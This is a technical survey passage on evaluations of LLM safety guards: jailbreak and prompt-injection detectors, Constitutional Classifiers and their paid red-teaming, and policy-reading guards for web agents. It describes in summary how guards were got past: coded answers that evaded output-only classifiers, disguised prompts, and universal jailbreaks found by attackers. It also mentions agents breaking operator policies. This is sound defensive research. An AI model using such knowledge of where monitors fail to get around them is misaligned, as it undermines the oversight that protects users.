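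*The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection* (Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn, 2025) tested several guards on jailbreaks and on harmful requests asked plainly. LLM Guard flagged about 80% of the jailbreaks but almost none of the plain requests. Meta's Prompt Guard flagged about 55% of the jailbreaks and 5% of the plain requests. (The main results table seems to have these two column headings swapped, judging by the paper's results for each category of harm.) GPT-4, asked only whether each prompt was harmful, caught about 87% of each kind and wrongly flagged 1.5% of harmless prompts. LLM Guard and Prompt Guard are meant to detect attacks, so missing plain requests is not entirely a fault, but their jailbreak scores evidently came from recognising the form of an attack.

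Training on many public data sets does not necessarily solve this. *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026) uses 18 data sets with about 105,000 prompts, merged into 17 for its main test. Six contain only malicious prompts and five only harmless ones, so a classifier could do well by recognising which data set a prompt came from. An ordinary random split would hide this, because prompts from every data set would appear in both the training and test data. The study therefore also holds out each data set in turn and tests classifiers on it.

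Even a good score on an unseen data set can be hard to interpret. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation* (2025) found that small classifiers based on older language models did as well on new data sets as guards that need much more compute. Either public data already cover the variety of jailbreaks and small classifiers are enough, or the public test sets are too similar to show the difference.

### Attacks made for another model, or for the guard itself

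Evaluators often reuse text that GCG or a similar program has optimised against one model. *Adversarial Prompt Evaluation*, for example, tested guards with GCG attacks computed against the chatbot model Vicuna 13B. *BELLS-O* (Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia, 2026), an independent comparison of 33 guards and general-purpose models, left out such attacks because the results depend on the model the attack was made for. A guard that scores low on reused attacks is vulnerable even to text aimed at another model, but a high score is only weak evidence that it would withstand an attacker who can try prompts on the guard itself.

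Guard models can also flag an attack because its text looks strange. Waibl and colleagues added a nonsense string, not optimised against any model, to both harmful and harmless requests. PIGuard, a small detector designed for prompt injection, flagged 48.5% of the harmful requests and 44% of the harmless ones. It was mostly reacting to the string, but a test with only harmful requests would have made it appear to catch nearly half of these attacks.

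Attacks designed for the guard being tested are more demanding. A single success proves that the guard has a weakness, but if every attempt fails, the test shows only that this method found no weakness with the time and access it had. R²-Guard's high score in 2024, for instance, came partly from an attack on an imitation of the guard, in a test without safe prompts.

### Constitutional Classifiers and paid attackers

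People can change their approach when one fails, so a high score against paid attackers is stronger evidence than a high score against a fixed program. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, has published the fullest account of such a test. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes guards against requests for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

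The name refers to a written "constitution" that lists permitted and forbidden kinds of content. Explaining high-school chemistry is permitted, for example, while helping someone acquire restricted chemicals is forbidden. The developers use it to produce training examples:

1. A language model without safety training writes requests covering both lists, then harmful and harmless answers to them.
2. Other programs translate and reword the examples or put them into the style of known jailbreaks.
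3. A model writes further attacks from descriptions of known techniques.
4. The developers add ordinary harmless text and train two classifiers, one for inputs and one for outputs.

The classifiers learn from the constitution's examples, so a change to the rules requires new examples and further training.

The output classifier checks an answer while the main model is still writing it. After each token, it estimates whether the complete answer will be harmful, and it stops the answer if the estimate passes a threshold. During training, the estimate is

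estimate = (1 − ω) × current score + ω × highest score so far

ω starts at 0 and rises to 1 over the first three quarters of training. Suppose the scores after three tokens are 0.2, 0.7 and 0.4. With a threshold of 0.6, the guard would stop at the second token, so in use the highest score determines whether it stops. Training on the highest score from the beginning can be unstable, so Sharma and colleagues introduce it gradually.

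In one test, 405 people were invited to attack a prototype, and 183 took an active part. Each participant had ten forbidden questions and could earn up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak, meaning one strategy that gets detailed answers to nearly all the questions in a field. The participants spent more than 3,000 hours on the attacks, with a best estimate of 4,720. None of the jailbreaks in their 113 reports got answers to all ten questions, even when an answer needed only half the detail of an unprotected model's answer to count. When full detail was required, none got answers to more than five.

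However, the prototype refused about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude's website. The result shows that a very strict guard can withstand a long attack, but this one was too strict for everyday work. The scoring also had flaws that favoured the attackers. Some of the best reports earned points with very long answers, or by changing a question until it was barely harmful.

Those changed questions also make replaying the recorded attacks a poor test of a guard. When Sharma and colleagues replayed a tenth of the attacks, only about 16% succeeded even on a model without safety training, so a guard that did nothing would have seemed to stop about 84%. Claude's normal safety training, which let 14% succeed, is a more useful baseline. Adding the input classifier reduced this to 2%, and adding both classifiers reduced it to 0.5%.

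Sharma and colleagues then built a more practical version for chemical weapons, using smaller classifiers and many more examples of permitted content. It cut the success rate of automatically generated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. It also raised the refusal rate by 0.38 percentage points and required 23.7% more computation. The increase in refusals was about 19 in a sample of 5,000 conversations, which is not statistically significant. The added refusals were more noticeable on chemistry questions, so the average understates the effect on people who work in that field.

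The same test included three guards made by prompting the larger Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of which reasoned step by step before its verdict. The trained classifiers stopped more attacks than any of the three, refused fewer ordinary requests and cost less. For this narrow subject, training on thousands of relevant examples helped more than a larger model and written reasoning.

The paid attackers in the paper never faced the practical version. Participants in a public demo in February 2025, also about chemical weapons, faced something closer to it. Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025), reports that 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on eight questions. Nobody got through all eight in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak.

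The demo was easier to attack because an automatic grader showed participants when an answer was detailed enough, and because Anthropic did not update the classifiers during the week. Still, a similar amount of effort had failed against the prototype, so the prototype probably succeeded partly because it was strict.

### The 2026 successor

*Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) begins with new attacks on the older design. Paid attackers found four universal jailbreaks, which took an average of 27 hours each. Many of the new attacks worked because the output classifier checked the answer without the question. An answer in coded language can look harmless without the prompt that set up the code.

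The first change was a single "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the prompt. This roughly halved the rate of serious jailbreaks but took 50% more computation. To reduce the computation, Cunningham and colleagues added a smaller classifier that checks all traffic and passes suspicious exchanges to the larger one. Many false alarms are acceptable at the first stage because a flag leads to a second check instead of a refusal.

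In the final system, a probe replaces the small classifier. It reads the internal activity that the main model produces anyway, so running it costs almost nothing. During training, its scores are averages over 16 tokens, which keeps one odd word from triggering an alarm. It passes about 5.5% of traffic to the larger classifier, and the system then combines the two:

final score = 0.55 × probe score + 0.45 × classifier score

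The probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes, so together they caught more attacks than either alone. But a probe needs access to the main model's internal activity, which developers who pay to use a closed model do not have.

In the table, a serious break is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of the eight test questions with at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. Cost is relative to the older design.

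| System | Serious breaks | Per 1,000 attempts | Cost | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Older design | 13 in 695,000 attempts | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Two stages | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final system faced about 1,736 hours of attacks, and nobody found a universal jailbreak. Its clearest improvement is a large saving in cost. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that the system adds about 1% to the cost of running the main model.

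The evidence that the final system is also harder to break is weaker, because it rests on a single break. At the two-stage version's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce about 1.7 breaks on average, so finding one does not indicate a difference. Even at the older design's rate, the average would be 3.7, and one break or none would occur by chance about 12% of the time. These estimates assume that all attempts were equally skilful, but they were not. Cunningham and colleagues also changed the questions and the rewards between tests.

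Anthropic reports an 87% fall in refusals, from 0.38% in 2025 to 0.05%. But the older design had a refusal rate of only 0.073% in the 2026 tests, and 0.05% is about a third lower than that. The probe alone flagged more harmless scientific requests than the external classifiers did, so scientists may again see more refusals than the average user.

Participants in the reward programme found no universal jailbreak for the two-stage version, but experts working outside the programme did, with considerable effort and automated tools. When paid red-teaming finds no universal jailbreak, the result therefore gives a rough idea of how much work an attack takes for people with the skills and incentives of those who tried, but it cannot show that no attack exists. These tests also cover only one family of dangers in a chatbot, so they provide little evidence about fraud or an agent's tool calls.

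### Prompts that no guard has seen

Outsiders cannot easily check these results, because Anthropic does not offer the classifiers as a separate product. Independent comparisons cover other guards, and some include newly written prompts. Until the evaluator publishes these prompts, a guard cannot score well by having memorised them, but a guard that scores well may still be vulnerable to kinds of attack that the evaluator did not think of.

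*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guards on 1,300 public prompts and 145 new ones. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B had the highest accuracy on the public prompts, at 91.0%, but only 33.8% on the new ones. IBM's Granite Guardian 3.2 fell only from 56.2% to 49.7%, and Young concludes that it generalised best.

These accuracy figures are misleading because the two sets contain different shares of harmless prompts, about 38% of the public set and 7% of the new one. A guard that allowed everything would appear to get much worse, scoring 38% and then 7%. Young's totals can be used to estimate recall instead. The estimates are ranges because they allow for any result on the ten harmless prompts in the new set.

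| Guard | Accuracy, public | Accuracy, new | Recall, public | Recall, new |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | 90–91% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard 7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | 84–85% | 37–44% |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 84.8% | 46.9% | 82–83% | 43–50% |
| Granite Guardian 3.2 | 56.2% | 49.7% | 49–51% | 46–53% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |

By this measure, the three strongest guards got much worse. Llama Guard 3 hardly changed, and its apparent fall of 26 points came from the mix of prompts. Granite Guardian 3.2 was also stable, but it caught only about half the harmful prompts in each set and wrongly flagged or failed to classify a third of the harmless ones.

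The falls may not be due only to the prompts being new. Young's prompts mostly present a harmful aim as ordinary business or research, which makes them harder than many public ones. Some labels are also doubtful. Young's example of a hard prompt is a question about what security mechanisms protect against social engineering (tricking people into giving access), which many people would consider reasonable.

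BELLS-O supports this explanation. Waibl and colleagues wrote 300 new prompts that clearly broke a rule and compared them with 420 from public data sets. The prompts are plain requests, not jailbreaks. The table shows the share that each guard caught.

| Guard | Public prompts | New prompts | Fall in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 97.9% | 91.0% | 6.9 |
| Granite Guardian 3.3 | 96.0% | 87.0% | 9.0 |
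| gpt-oss-safeguard-20b (reasoning) | 92.9% | 81.7% | 11.2 |
| WildGuard | 96.7% | 85.0% | 11.7 |
| PolyGuard-Qwen | 98.6% | 84.8% | 13.8 |
| ThinkGuard (reasoning) | 91.7% | 76.0% | 15.7 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 80.6% | 52.0% | 28.6 |

Qwen3Guard caught 91% of these new prompts but only about a third of Young's. Part of the difference may come from its "controversial" verdict, which Waibl and colleagues counted as harmful. Counting it as safe would have lowered the model's recall on all their harmful prompts from 94.9% to 82.3%. That is still far above a third, so disguised prompts and doubtful labels probably explain more of the drop in Young's test than the newness of the prompts does.

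The two reasoning guards were no more robust than the plain classifiers. They fell by 11 and 16 points, while most of the others fell by between 7 and 14. But this is weak evidence about reasoning itself. Waibl and colleagues set configurable reasoning to its minimum for the general-purpose models, and may have done the same for gpt-oss-safeguard. They also accepted a verdict only at the start of a reply, so ThinkGuard apparently gave its verdict before its explanation. Neither they nor Young tested GuardReasoner or RSafe.

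New prompts can favour some guards in less obvious ways. In the first run of BELLS-O, a small model from the French company Mistral scored 97%, well ahead of the others. Another Mistral model had written some of the prompts, and Waibl and colleagues suspected that the small model was responding to that model's style. After they had a different model reword those prompts, the small model's score fell to 94%, while the other scores barely changed.

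### Harmless requests that look like attacks

To make jailbreaks, Waibl and colleagues disguised new requests in 13 ways, such as encoding the text or using role-play. They also disguised harmless requests, so a guard could not do well just by recognising the disguise. The table compares these new prompts with In-the-Wild, a public collection of jailbreaks people had shared online. The last column gives false alarms on the disguised harmless requests.

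| System | Public jailbreaks caught | New jailbreaks caught | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lakera Guard | 97.5% | 85.7% | 53.6% |
| PIGuard | 91.8% | 53.5% | 52.3% |
| LLM Guard | 72.0% | 55.7% | 56.6% |
| Prompt Guard 2 (86M) | 93.1% | about 18% | 12.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 84.2% | 84.4% | 7.8% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 83.6% | 83.4% | 7.4% |

The first four are dedicated attack detectors. All of them did worse on the new jailbreaks, and Prompt Guard 2 missed more than four fifths of them. The last two are general-purpose models given a short instruction to classify each prompt as harmful or not, and their scores barely changed. The new set contains different kinds of attack from the public one, so the detectors did worse because the techniques were unfamiliar as well as the wording.

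PIGuard and LLM Guard flagged harmful and harmless requests at almost the same rate, so in this test their alarms gave almost no information about whether a request was harmful. Developers of such detectors could argue that disguised requests should be blocked anyway, since ordinary users have little reason to disguise harmless ones. That policy is defensible for some products, but detection rates under it measure how well a guard spots disguises rather than harm. PIGuard does much better at its main job, detecting prompt injections. It caught 92.1% of them with a 0.3% false alarm rate, while no general-purpose model caught more than 69.2%.

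Across all the jailbreak sets that included harmless prompts, the median false positive rate was 50.4% for dedicated detectors and 14.2% for general-purpose models. Lakera Guard had the highest average detection rate of any system, 95.3%, but wrongly flagged 81.9% of the harmless prompts. GPT-5.2 caught 90.5% and wrongly flagged 15.9%. Newer or larger models often had fewer false alarms than older or smaller ones in the same family, but they rarely caught more attacks.

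General-purpose models also did worse when several disguises were combined, with their median false positive rate rising from 2.8% for one technique to 23.2% for three or more. However, the harmless prompts in that test were all versions of one sentence. Waibl and colleagues tested specialised guards only on their main task, so the jailbreak tests included no reasoning guards. BELLS-O therefore cannot show whether reasoning guards resist unfamiliar jailbreaks better than plain classifiers.

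Most guards in BELLS-O raised almost no false alarms on undisguised harmless requests. Qwen3Guard, gpt-oss-safeguard and ThinkGuard flagged none of the 300, which is consistent with a true false-alarm rate of up to 1.3%. But Waibl and colleagues chose only clearly harmless requests. Qwen3Guard misjudged 8.8% of the harmless prompts in Young's test, which took most of them from OpenAssistant, a public collection of conversations written by people.

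## Late 2025 to 2026: Guards that read a new policy at run time

Most of the guards described so far learn during training what to block. Anthropic's classifiers, for example, need new examples and further training whenever the written rules behind them change. From autumn 2025, several developers released guards that read the policy at run time, along with the content they check. The operator can change what such a guard blocks by editing the policy.

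Suppose someone posts this message on a forum: "To see other players through walls, run this program before the match starts." Two forums might have these policies:

| Policy | Correct verdict |
|---|---|
| Gaming forum: members may discuss cheating but may not explain how to do it. | block |
| Forum for developers of anti-cheat software: members may explain how cheats work but may not share players' personal data. | allow |

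The message is the same in both cases, so a guard can only get both right by reading the policy. *PolicyShiftGuard* (2026) tests image guards this way, pairing one image with two policies that require opposite verdicts.

Llama Guard could already read a list of categories from its prompt, but it had learned from lists of harmful content and did badly on other kinds of rules. *Towards Policy-Adaptive Image Guardrail* (2026) shows that a guard trained on only one policy can do badly under others. It trained each image guard on one of five levels of strictness and tested it on all five. Under the loosest policy every image is safe, and a guard fine-tuned on it answered "safe" whatever policy it received. This is unsurprising because the guard never saw an unsafe example, but a guard trained on the strictest policy also did much worse under the two loosest ones.

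### gpt-oss-safeguard

In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard in two sizes, with about 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. Anyone may download and modify the models. A developer supplies a policy and the content to check, which can be a user's message, a model's response or a whole conversation. The guard returns its reasoning and a verdict, and the developer decides what to do with them. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) suggests uses beyond safety, such as screening a shopping site for fake reviews.

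The models are a public version of Safety Reasoner, an internal OpenAI tool. OpenAI trained Safety Reasoner by reinforcement learning, rewarding verdicts that matched those of human experts.

OpenAI's main test gives the guard several policies at once and counts an answer as correct only if the verdict is right for every policy. A guard that is right 90% of the time on each of five policies would therefore pass only 59% of the time if its errors were independent. Both sizes of gpt-oss-safeguard beat the much larger gpt-5-thinking on this test. They also scored slightly higher than it on OpenAI's public moderation data, but slightly lower on ToxicChat.

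*Shieldstral* (Calvi, Sooriyarachchi and colleagues, 2026) is a better source of scores for comparison with other companies' guards. It reports an F1 of 0.849 for the smaller gpt-oss-safeguard on standard text tests, and 0.941 on a test of newly defined harm categories. Calvi and colleagues tested the model as a rival to their own guard, so they had no reason to inflate its scores.

OpenAI names two weaknesses of gpt-oss-safeguard. The first is that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of well-labelled examples can still be more accurate, so a developer facing a complex risk may prefer to train one. Reading the policy at run time is more useful when a harm is new or changing, or when the developer has too few examples to train on.

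The other weakness is the amount of computing power required. In some recent launches, OpenAI used as much as 16% of its total computing power on safety reasoning. To limit this, it first runs small, fast classifiers for subjects such as biology and self-harm, and sends only the relevant content to Safety Reasoner. In some other cases, Safety Reasoner runs in the background while the user sees the response, and OpenAI intervenes if it finds a problem. A background check would often come too late to stop an agent's action.

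### DynaGuard and its 40,000 policies

A guard can learn to read policies by training on many of them. In *DynaGuard*, Hoover, Baherwani and colleagues (2025) handwrote about 500 rules and used language models to expand the set to 5,000. One rule is "Do not give discounts", and another allows returns only for orders from the last 60 days. They combined the rules into 40,000 policies and had language models write conversations in which a chatbot either followed or broke them.

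GPT-4o labelled the conversations by checking one rule at a time, which is easier than judging a whole policy at once, as DynaGuard must. Hoover and colleagues trained DynaGuard on these conversations and an equal amount of ordinary safety data. The operator can turn its reasoning on or off.

The test set contains 543 conversations. None of its rules appear in the training data, and its policies have a median of 10 rules, compared with 4 in training. The table shows F1 on these new policies and the average on six standard safety tests.

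| Guard | New policies | Safety tests |
|---|---|---|
| DynaGuard 8B, with reasoning | 0.731 | 0.811 |
| DynaGuard 8B, without reasoning | 0.725 | 0.796 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.701 | 0.769 |
| Qwen3-8B, DynaGuard's starting model | 0.607 | 0.688 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, without reasoning | 0.511 | 0.751 |
| GuardReasoner 8B, with reasoning | 0.220 | 0.815 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 0.131 | 0.721 |

GuardReasoner had the highest average on the safety tests but did very badly on the new policies, especially when it reasoned. It had learned to reason about harmful content, and most of the rules in the new policies are about other things. DynaGuard did well on both, although an F1 of 0.731 still means many errors.

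Hoover and colleagues also trained a 4B model in different ways to find the source of the gain.

| Training | New policies | WildGuard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.267 | 0.410 |
| Safety data, with reasoning | 0.333 | 0.796 |
| Made-to-order policies, verdicts only | 0.759 | 0.532 |
| Made-to-order policies, with reasoning | 0.754 | 0.680 |

Training on varied policies accounts for nearly all the improvement on new ones, and reasoning added nothing to it. Reasoning did seem to help on WildGuard's safety prompts, which were unlike anything in the custom policies. However, the version with reasoning also had a round of reinforcement learning, which may account for some of that gain.

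A guard can score well on new policies without relying on the particular rule that was violated. *LPG* (2026) tested for this by taking conversations that violated a policy and deleting only the violated rule, which made "safe" the correct verdict. DynaGuard 8B switched to "safe" in only 36% of cases. The general-purpose model Qwen3-4B switched in 64%, or 82% when it reasoned first. The test favors models that tend to answer "safe", so the gap may overstate how much more Qwen3-4B relies on the rule. Even so, DynaGuard often seems to flag content that looks like a violation, whether or not the policy forbids it.

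The policy's level of detail also matters. *PolicyGuard* (2026) describes a guard that checks for data leaks from coding agents. With a full policy in ordinary language, it classified 96.8% of 927 prompts correctly. The same model scored 64.6% with a one-line instruction and 61.4% with irrelevant text in place of the policy. A vague policy is therefore likely to produce poor verdicts, even with a capable model.

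### PolicyGuard-4B: policies for web agents

Guarding agents is harder because a rule may apply to a whole series of actions. A shopping agent with a $200 budget can exceed it by adding several items that each cost well under $200. *Learning Efficient Guardrails for Compliance* (Wen, Mo and colleagues, 2026) presents PolicyGuard-4B, a guard for such cases first released in October 2025. PolicyGuard-4B is unrelated to the data-leak guard.

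Wen and colleagues started with 733 trajectories of a web agent working on five simulated sites: a shop, the shop's administration pages, GitLab, Reddit and a map service. GPT-4o wrote two or three policies for each trajectory, such as a ban on clicking "Delete" without a confirmation step. They removed unsuitable policies and matched the remaining 2,195 with trajectories to make 59,997 pairs, about 42% of which are violations. PolicyGuard-4B takes a policy and a trajectory and outputs "violation" or "no violation", without any reasoning. The table shows its results on trajectories that were not in its training data.

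| Model | Accuracy | F1 | Milliseconds per case |
|---|---|---|---|
| PolicyGuard-4B | 90.1% | 0.876 | 22.5 |
| Qwen3-4B, untrained for this task | 69.0% | 0.535 | 25.6 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 89.6% | 0.877 | 51.3 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 90.5% | 0.888 | 305 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 89.8% | 0.868 | 1,238 |
| Llama Guard 3 | 42.5% | 0.595 | 165 |

Training made a small model about as accurate as much larger ones, and far faster. The test cannot show which of the top four is best, because another language model, gpt-oss-120b, assigned most of the labels, and people who relabelled 287 pairs agreed with only 89.8% of the original labels. Llama Guard 3's scores are almost exactly what a guard would get by flagging everything.

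About 90% of PolicyGuard-4B's errors were missed violations. If violations are as common in the test set as in the full data, its recall was roughly 81% and its false positive rate about 1.5%. It made more mistakes on long trajectories, and it often failed to notice that an agent had skipped a final confirmation.

To test whether the guard can catch violations early, Wen and colleagues cut violating trajectories down to their first one to five steps and relabelled them. PolicyGuard-4B averaged 85.3% accuracy on these fragments. Surprisingly, it was most accurate with one step (91.0%) and least accurate with five (81.9%). Wen and colleagues suggest that the first action often reveals the agent's intent and that the harmless steps after it add noise.

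A simpler explanation is that few agents have broken a rule after one step, so a guard that almost always answers "no violation" would usually be right. Llama 3.2 3B, which rarely recognised violations in full trajectories, was 90.9% accurate with one step and 56.9% with five. Wen and colleagues report only accuracy for this test, so the test is weak evidence that PolicyGuard-4B can spot violations early.

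The results on unfamiliar sites are stronger. Wen and colleagues trained the guard on four of the sites and tested it on the fifth, repeating this for each site. Accuracy averaged 90.8% on the unfamiliar site and 93.3% on familiar ones. But all five sites had policies produced by the same process and used the same simple list of actions, so a coding agent or a company's internal software would differ more from the training sites.

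In a live test, PolicyGuard-4B checked each action before the agent carried it out. If the guard blocked an action, the agent tried again. The guard blocked 72% of the actions that violated a policy, and the share of tasks the agent completed without a violation rose from 10.2% to 16.3%. Those percentages match 5 and 8 tasks out of 49, so the improvement may be only three tasks. The guard added about 0.27 seconds over ten steps, while the agent took nearly three seconds per step.

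### RePolicy: choosing the right policy

DynaGuard and PolicyGuard-4B both receive the policy they should apply. A company may have dozens of policies, and a guard that consults the wrong one can reach the wrong verdict even if it reads that policy correctly. In *RePolicy*, Jiang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) trained a 4B guard to choose which policy to apply from a library of 30 policies containing 358 clauses.

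RePolicy sees the trajectory and a short description of what each policy covers. It requests up to five policies, reads them in full, and writes a brief explanation followed by a verdict. Jiang and colleagues fine-tuned it on more than 20,000 artificial trajectories, each paired with the policy that applies, and then trained it with reinforcement learning. The reward depends on the format and the verdict, as RSafe's did, and also on whether RePolicy requested the correct policy. Jiang and colleagues shuffled the policies, renamed them and added decoys to keep the guard from memorising positions or names.

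Reinforcement learning raised the share of cases in which RePolicy requested the correct policy from 94.4% to 98.5%. The average number of policies it requested also rose, from 1.9 to 3.2. The reward does not penalise extra requests, so RePolicy may have improved partly by requesting more policies. It still chose decoys less than 1% of the time, so it was not requesting policies at random.

RePolicy averaged an F1 of 0.882 on six tests of agent safety. Claude Sonnet 4.6 was the best of the other models at 0.842, and DynaGuard 4B, which could use the same policies, scored 0.765. Fine-tuning raised RePolicy's starting model from 0.585 to 0.870, and reinforcement learning then added 0.012.

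Results from two of the six tests call for caution. AgentHazard contains only unsafe trajectories, so it cannot measure false alarms. Without it, RePolicy's lead over the best general-purpose model shrinks slightly, to 0.036. On OpenAgentSafety, reinforcement learning lowered RePolicy's F1 from 0.722 to 0.628. A guard that flagged every trajectory in that test would score 0.791, higher than any model in the comparison.

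### Adapting without long reasoning

Shieldstral and SingGuard-NSFA, both from 2026, adapt to new rules or risks without writing out their reasoning first. Shieldstral turns each rule into a yes-or-no question. The operator supplies an instruction on how strict to be, a question such as "Does this content promote violence?", and the text or image to check. The model, which has 3 billion parameters, gives the words "yes" and "no" a raw score each, and the guard combines them into one number:

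score = e^(yes) ÷ [e^(yes) + e^(no)]

If "yes" scores 2 and "no" scores 1, the result is 0.73, which is above 0.5, so the guard flags the content. Each judgment takes one pass through the model, but a policy with 30 separate rules needs 30 questions unless the operator combines some of them.

Calvi and colleagues paired the same content with different questions to teach the model to pay attention to the question. A text describing a kidnapping should get "yes" to a question about kidnapping but "no" to one about physical violence, even though the text is harmful. A guard that only recognises harm in general would wrongly answer "yes" to the second question.

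Shieldstral matched gpt-oss-safeguard-20b's F1 of 0.849 on standard text tests. On new categories it scored 0.913, against 0.941 for gpt-oss-safeguard, which has nearly seven times as many parameters and reasons at length. Shieldstral did much worse than gpt-oss-safeguard on prompts in some languages, including Indonesian, where it scored 0.555 against 0.785.

Of the 12 broad groups of new categories in the test, 10 have a counterpart in the training data, although Calvi and colleagues drew up the test categories separately and used different models to write the test examples. For example, training had two categories for privacy, and the test had four, including identity theft and publishing someone's address. The test therefore mostly measures whether Shieldstral can follow new boundaries between familiar harms.

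SingGuard-NSFA handles a new risk by adding a small classifier for it, called a head. Li, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *SingGuard-NSFA*, trained models to reason about threats to agents, such as prompt injection, data theft and misuse of tools. They then froze the models and trained a head for each type of threat. Each head uses the model's internal activity at the last token to estimate the probability of its threat. The guard flags the input if any head's estimate exceeds 0.5.

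Adding a head leaves the model and the other heads unchanged. But someone still has to collect labelled examples of the new risk, because the heads do not take a written policy as input. R²-Guard similarly needed a separate classifier for each new category.

The heads take 45 to 57 milliseconds per input, compared with 3.6 to 7.2 seconds when the model writes out its reasoning. With the largest model, the heads were almost as accurate as written reasoning on Li and colleagues' own test of user requests, with an F1 of 0.964 against 0.970. On examples adapted from five public data sets, both methods scored about 0.91. F1 can be that high despite many false alarms because about two thirds of those examples are unsafe. The published figures imply that the heads wrongly flagged about 37% of the safe ones.

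To test how well the design extends, Li and colleagues added a head for ordinary harmful content, which the model had not been trained to detect. With this head, the model scored 0.865 on requests and 0.871 on responses, compared with 0.874 and 0.880 for the best guard. They also added their heads for agent threats to Llama Guard 3. Its recall on their test of user requests rose from 52.5% to 94.1%, but its false positive rate, calculated from the published scores, rose from about 2% to 23%. Many of the safe requests in the test were designed to resemble attacks, so ordinary traffic should cause fewer false alarms.

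Speed should not limit the number of heads. When Li and colleagues copied the existing heads until there were 50,000, the guard took only 9 milliseconds longer. Accuracy may be a bigger problem. Any head can trigger an alarm, so small error rates add up, as they did when GPT-4o checked one rule at a time in ShieldAgent's tests. SingGuard-NSFA also reads only one message at a time, so it cannot catch an attack that takes several steps.

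*Jev-Guard* (2026) checks agents' actions against a tree of policies that the operator can edit. It was as accurate as a fine-tuned model that generates its answer as text (93.7% versus 93.4%) and nearly nine times as fast, measured by median delay. On PrimeVul, a dataset of software vulnerabilities, it scored 96.9% on single functions but only 50.0% on pairs of functions, which is no better than guessing. This suggests it may struggle to distinguish pieces of code that differ only in a small but important detail.

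### Two meanings of "unseen threat"

An unseen threat can be a known harm that the guard was not trained on but that a written rule describes. The guard can catch this kind of threat only if it can apply the rule. An unseen threat can also be a harm that nobody has written a rule for, and a guard that relies on the policy then has no rule to apply.

The experiments in this section test harms that people had already identified. DynaGuard had to apply rules missing from its training data, PolicyGuard-4B had to work on an unfamiliar site, and Shieldstral had to answer questions about redrawn categories. In all three tests, the evaluators supplied the relevant rule. SingGuard-NSFA's new heads had labelled examples of the new risk, so its test shows how easily the guard can learn an identified risk.

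Guard models struggle to identify even known harms when the policy is complicated. *SafePyramid* asks models to name every rule that a conversation breaks, from policies with about 20 rules on average. GPT-5.5, the best model tested, named exactly the right set in 54.0% of cases when the rules were independent. The figure fell to 35.3% when rules had exceptions and conditions, and to 12.9% when the policy also used invented concepts that no model could have seen in training. This scoring is strict, because a model that judged each of 20 rules correctly 97% of the time would get the whole set right only about 54% of the time. But the steep fall suggests that models still rely on familiar ideas of harm when they read a policy.

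None of these experiments measures how well a guard catches harms that no rule covers. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they assume RePolicy's library contains a suitable policy. The deletion test in *LPG* comes closest, because it removes a rule and keeps the behaviour that the rule covered. However, it counts flagging that behaviour as an error. That is the right standard for a guard that should follow only its policy, but a guard that met it perfectly would also allow any harm that the policy's writers did not foresee.

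Operators can reduce this gap by writing broad rules, such as a ban on any irreversible action the user did not ask for. But the guard has to determine which actions such rules cover, and they are likely to block more harmless work. OpenAI often starts with stricter policies when it launches a model and adjusts them as it learns which risks are real. It can change Safety Reasoner's policy faster than it could retrain a classifier, which shortens the time between discovering a harm and blocking it.

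## October 2025: What reasoning does to false alarms

Most of what a guard checks is harmless, so operators want false alarms to be very rare. The scores given so far for reasoning guards, mostly F1 at a single threshold, do not show how well the guards work when false alarms must be that rare. Chegini, Kazemi and colleagues (2025) measured this at Apple in *Reasoning's Razor* by having the same models judge the same texts with reasoning on and off. Reasoning usually made the models slightly more accurate. But when a guard could wrongly flag no more than 1% of safe texts, it missed many more unsafe ones with reasoning than without.

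### How to get a score from a verdict

Chegini and colleagues calculated each score from the probabilities of the two verdict words, much as Llama Guard and Shieldstral do. With reasoning off, they gave the model the start of an answer, up to the point where the next word should be "Safe" or "Unsafe". With reasoning on, they let the model write its reasoning first and then added the start of the verdict. In both modes,

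score = P("Unsafe") ÷ [P("Unsafe") + P("Safe")]

By default, the guard flags a text if its score is above 0.5.

To measure recall at a 1% false positive rate, an evaluator raises the threshold until the guard wrongly flags no more than 1% of safe texts, then measures what share of unsafe texts it still flags. In a test with 1,000 safe texts, at most ten may score above the threshold. A 1% limit is reasonable, since Anthropic's latest classifiers refuse only about 0.05% of traffic.

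Like AUPRC, this measure depends only on the order of the scores, so recall falls only if some safe texts that scored below unsafe ones now score as high or higher.

### Recall under a strict limit

For their main safety test, Chegini and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 8B on GuardReasoner's training data, including the written reasoning, and tested it on nine sets of prompts and responses. At the default threshold, reasoning raised accuracy from 76.9% to 80.6%. But with reasoning on, the guard wrongly flagged 15.3% of safe texts, which is far too many for most products. The table shows its recall under stricter limits on false alarms.

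| Safe texts wrongly flagged, at most | Recall with reasoning | Recall without reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 3.7% | 19.8% |
| 1% | 13.8% | 40.0% |
| 3% | 32.2% | 54.8% |
| 5% | 46.0% | 62.6% |

Suppose this guard screens a million prompts, of which 10,000 are unsafe.

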